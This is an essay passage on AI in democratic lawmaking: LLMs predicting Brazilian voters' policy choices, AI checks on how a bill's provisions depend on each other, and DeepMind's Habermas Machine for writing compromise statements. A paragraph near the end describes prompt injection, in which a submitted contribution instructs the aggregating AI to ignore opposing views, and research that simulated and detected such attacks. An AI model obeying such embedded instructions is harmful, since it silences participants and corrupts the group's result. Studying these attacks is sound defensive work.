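The argument for this danger rests on a model of voting. The evidence on how well AI predicts people's choices is more limited. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used data from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In the experiment, 267 volunteers chose the policy they preferred from pairs taken from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies, or about 33 per person.

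The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with personal details such as their age, education and political views. The models then predicted the choices of the other half. The best was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a *bundle rule*, which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero, whose thesis includes the study, reports that the models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers preferred one of Lula's policies, every model predicted it at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the bundle rule. The models were also right in 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, for which the bundle rule makes no prediction. So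 people's views on single policies differ from their side's package in ways a model can partly learn.

A policy's total support matters more to a drafter than each person's choices. The models improved estimates of total support most when there was little data. The choices of a random 5% of volunteers, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in how often the whole group chose each policy. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the improvement was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

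None of this shows that a drafter could find the limit for riders. The volunteers compared single policies and never voted on a package. Someone who prefers new homes to a tax on empty ones may or may not accept the tax to get the homes. A policy can also lose most of its comparisons but still win a Yes-or-No vote against the old law, because people may like it more than the old law but like the alternatives even more.

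The 267 volunteers were more liberal than conservative, and the researchers don't claim that they represent Brazil. All six models predicted the preferences of liberals and graduates more accurately than those of other people. Gudiño-Rosero contrasts this with work by Santurkar and colleagues, in which models came closest to the opinions of young, low-income moderates without a high-school education. The bias seems to depend on the model and the questions, so no single adjustment can correct it. Some models also changed their answer when the researchers reversed the order of the two policies.

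These were small or early models. The far more capable models of late 2026 would probably score higher on the same test, but the data would still lack votes on packages. A drafter would need data in which people accept or reject whole combinations, like the pension reforms in the Swiss experiment by Häusermann and colleagues.

Gudiño and colleagues hope to use prediction for the opposite purpose. They propose *augmented democracy*, in which each citizen has a software agent that predicts their views and helps them take part in many more decisions. People accept packages partly because judging every policy is too much work. An agent could in principle rank all 4,096 versions of the housing act for its owner, which no voter could do by hand.

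An agent that was right about each provision 77% of the time, though, would get nearly three of the twelve wrong on average. It would also have to predict which provisions its owner wanted only in combination. Errors might cancel out across a large electorate if they were random, but the differences between liberals and conservatives and between graduates and others suggest they aren't random. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for full use in such a system.

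### Finding links, setting prices and writing the second draft

AI could make a veto by provision safer by showing in advance what each provision depends on. The UAE plans a similar system, which would find "gaps, conflicts and redundancies" between laws and help draft new ones within limits that humans set, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. The plan prioritizes clear and coherent law over faster law. The system is not yet in use, so this describes only what its designers intend.

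Such a map would help in cases like Oregon's, where a cut in truckers' charges depended on a tax increase that voters rejected. A program that traced every figure based on the fuel tax should have found that dependence before the petition began. Sanders and Schneier give a similar example of an insurance bill that lists the same kinds of disaster many times but omits one of them in one place. AI is better suited to checking this kind of consistency than to judging whether a bargain is fair.

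A drafter could also publish the consequences of rejecting each provision. Voters deciding on the tax on empty homes could see that rejecting it would mean 10,000 fewer homes, or a higher tax on something else. Oregon's fiscal analysts already estimated the revenue from each tax increase, so the idea doesn't depend on AI. AI might make it practical to produce estimates for every provision and likely combination.

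Prices can also mislead. Drafters who want to protect the tax could assume the legislature would never find the money elsewhere, although Oregon's lawmakers found some before the vote. An independent office should therefore set the assumptions, or at least publish a second estimate beside the drafters'.

The hardest question is what to do after voters remove a provision. An AI system could quickly rewrite the housing act without the tax, reducing the number of homes to fit the remaining money. But voters who rejected a tax have not approved 3,000 homes instead of 10,000. If officials could put the new text into force directly, they could use a veto to write law, much as Wisconsin's governor can.

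One answer is to prepare the alternatives before the vote. With four blocks, the drafters would need 16 versions of the act, which a lawyer could check in two working days at an hour each. Checking 4,096 versions at the same speed would take about two years of full-time work. AI could write all of them quickly, but legislators would have to trust versions that nobody had read.

They can avoid most of this work by writing conditions for the few links that matter. For example, the act could provide that if the tax fails, the state will build only as many homes as it has money for. Voters would then know the consequence when they decide on the tax, and nobody would have to redraft the act afterwards. Anything the conditions do not cover should go back to the legislature as a new law, open to challenge like any other.

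### Compromises written by AI

People can also use AI to look for a text that those with different views will accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top statement. Members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

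More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. This is good evidence that AI can write statements that people with different opinions like, though the margin is modest and the mediators were not professionals.

A group statement is also much easier to agree on than a law. It can call for affordable housing funded by those who can best bear the cost, whereas the housing act has to specify the tax and who will pay it. And the participants did not choose between a binding text and an existing law, so the 56% can't be used to predict whether such a compromise would survive a referendum.

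Gudiño-Rosero applied a similar method to Swiss politics. He built AI agents to represent members of parliament, using their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. Agents from the same party then discussed twelve bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, and produced a statement on each. The statements often covered more of the members' views than the party's official communications did, mainly for parties on the left and in the centre.

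That could help a drafter anticipate objections. But a statement that covers more views does not necessarily have more support, and a party may deliberately leave internal disagreements out of its official position. The members did not take part, so they neither approved the statements nor made any bargain.

Systems that turn many opinions into one text are also open to a new kind of manipulation. In a *prompt injection*, someone submits a contribution that works as an instruction to the AI, for instance to ignore opposing views. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment, studied how their success depended on the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric, and tested ways to detect and resist them. Agencies that use AI to sort public comments could face the same problem, since anyone can submit a comment.

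An AI-written compromise should therefore go on the ballot as a rival to the original act. Supporters of the original could point out what the compromise gave up, and voters could still choose the old law over both.
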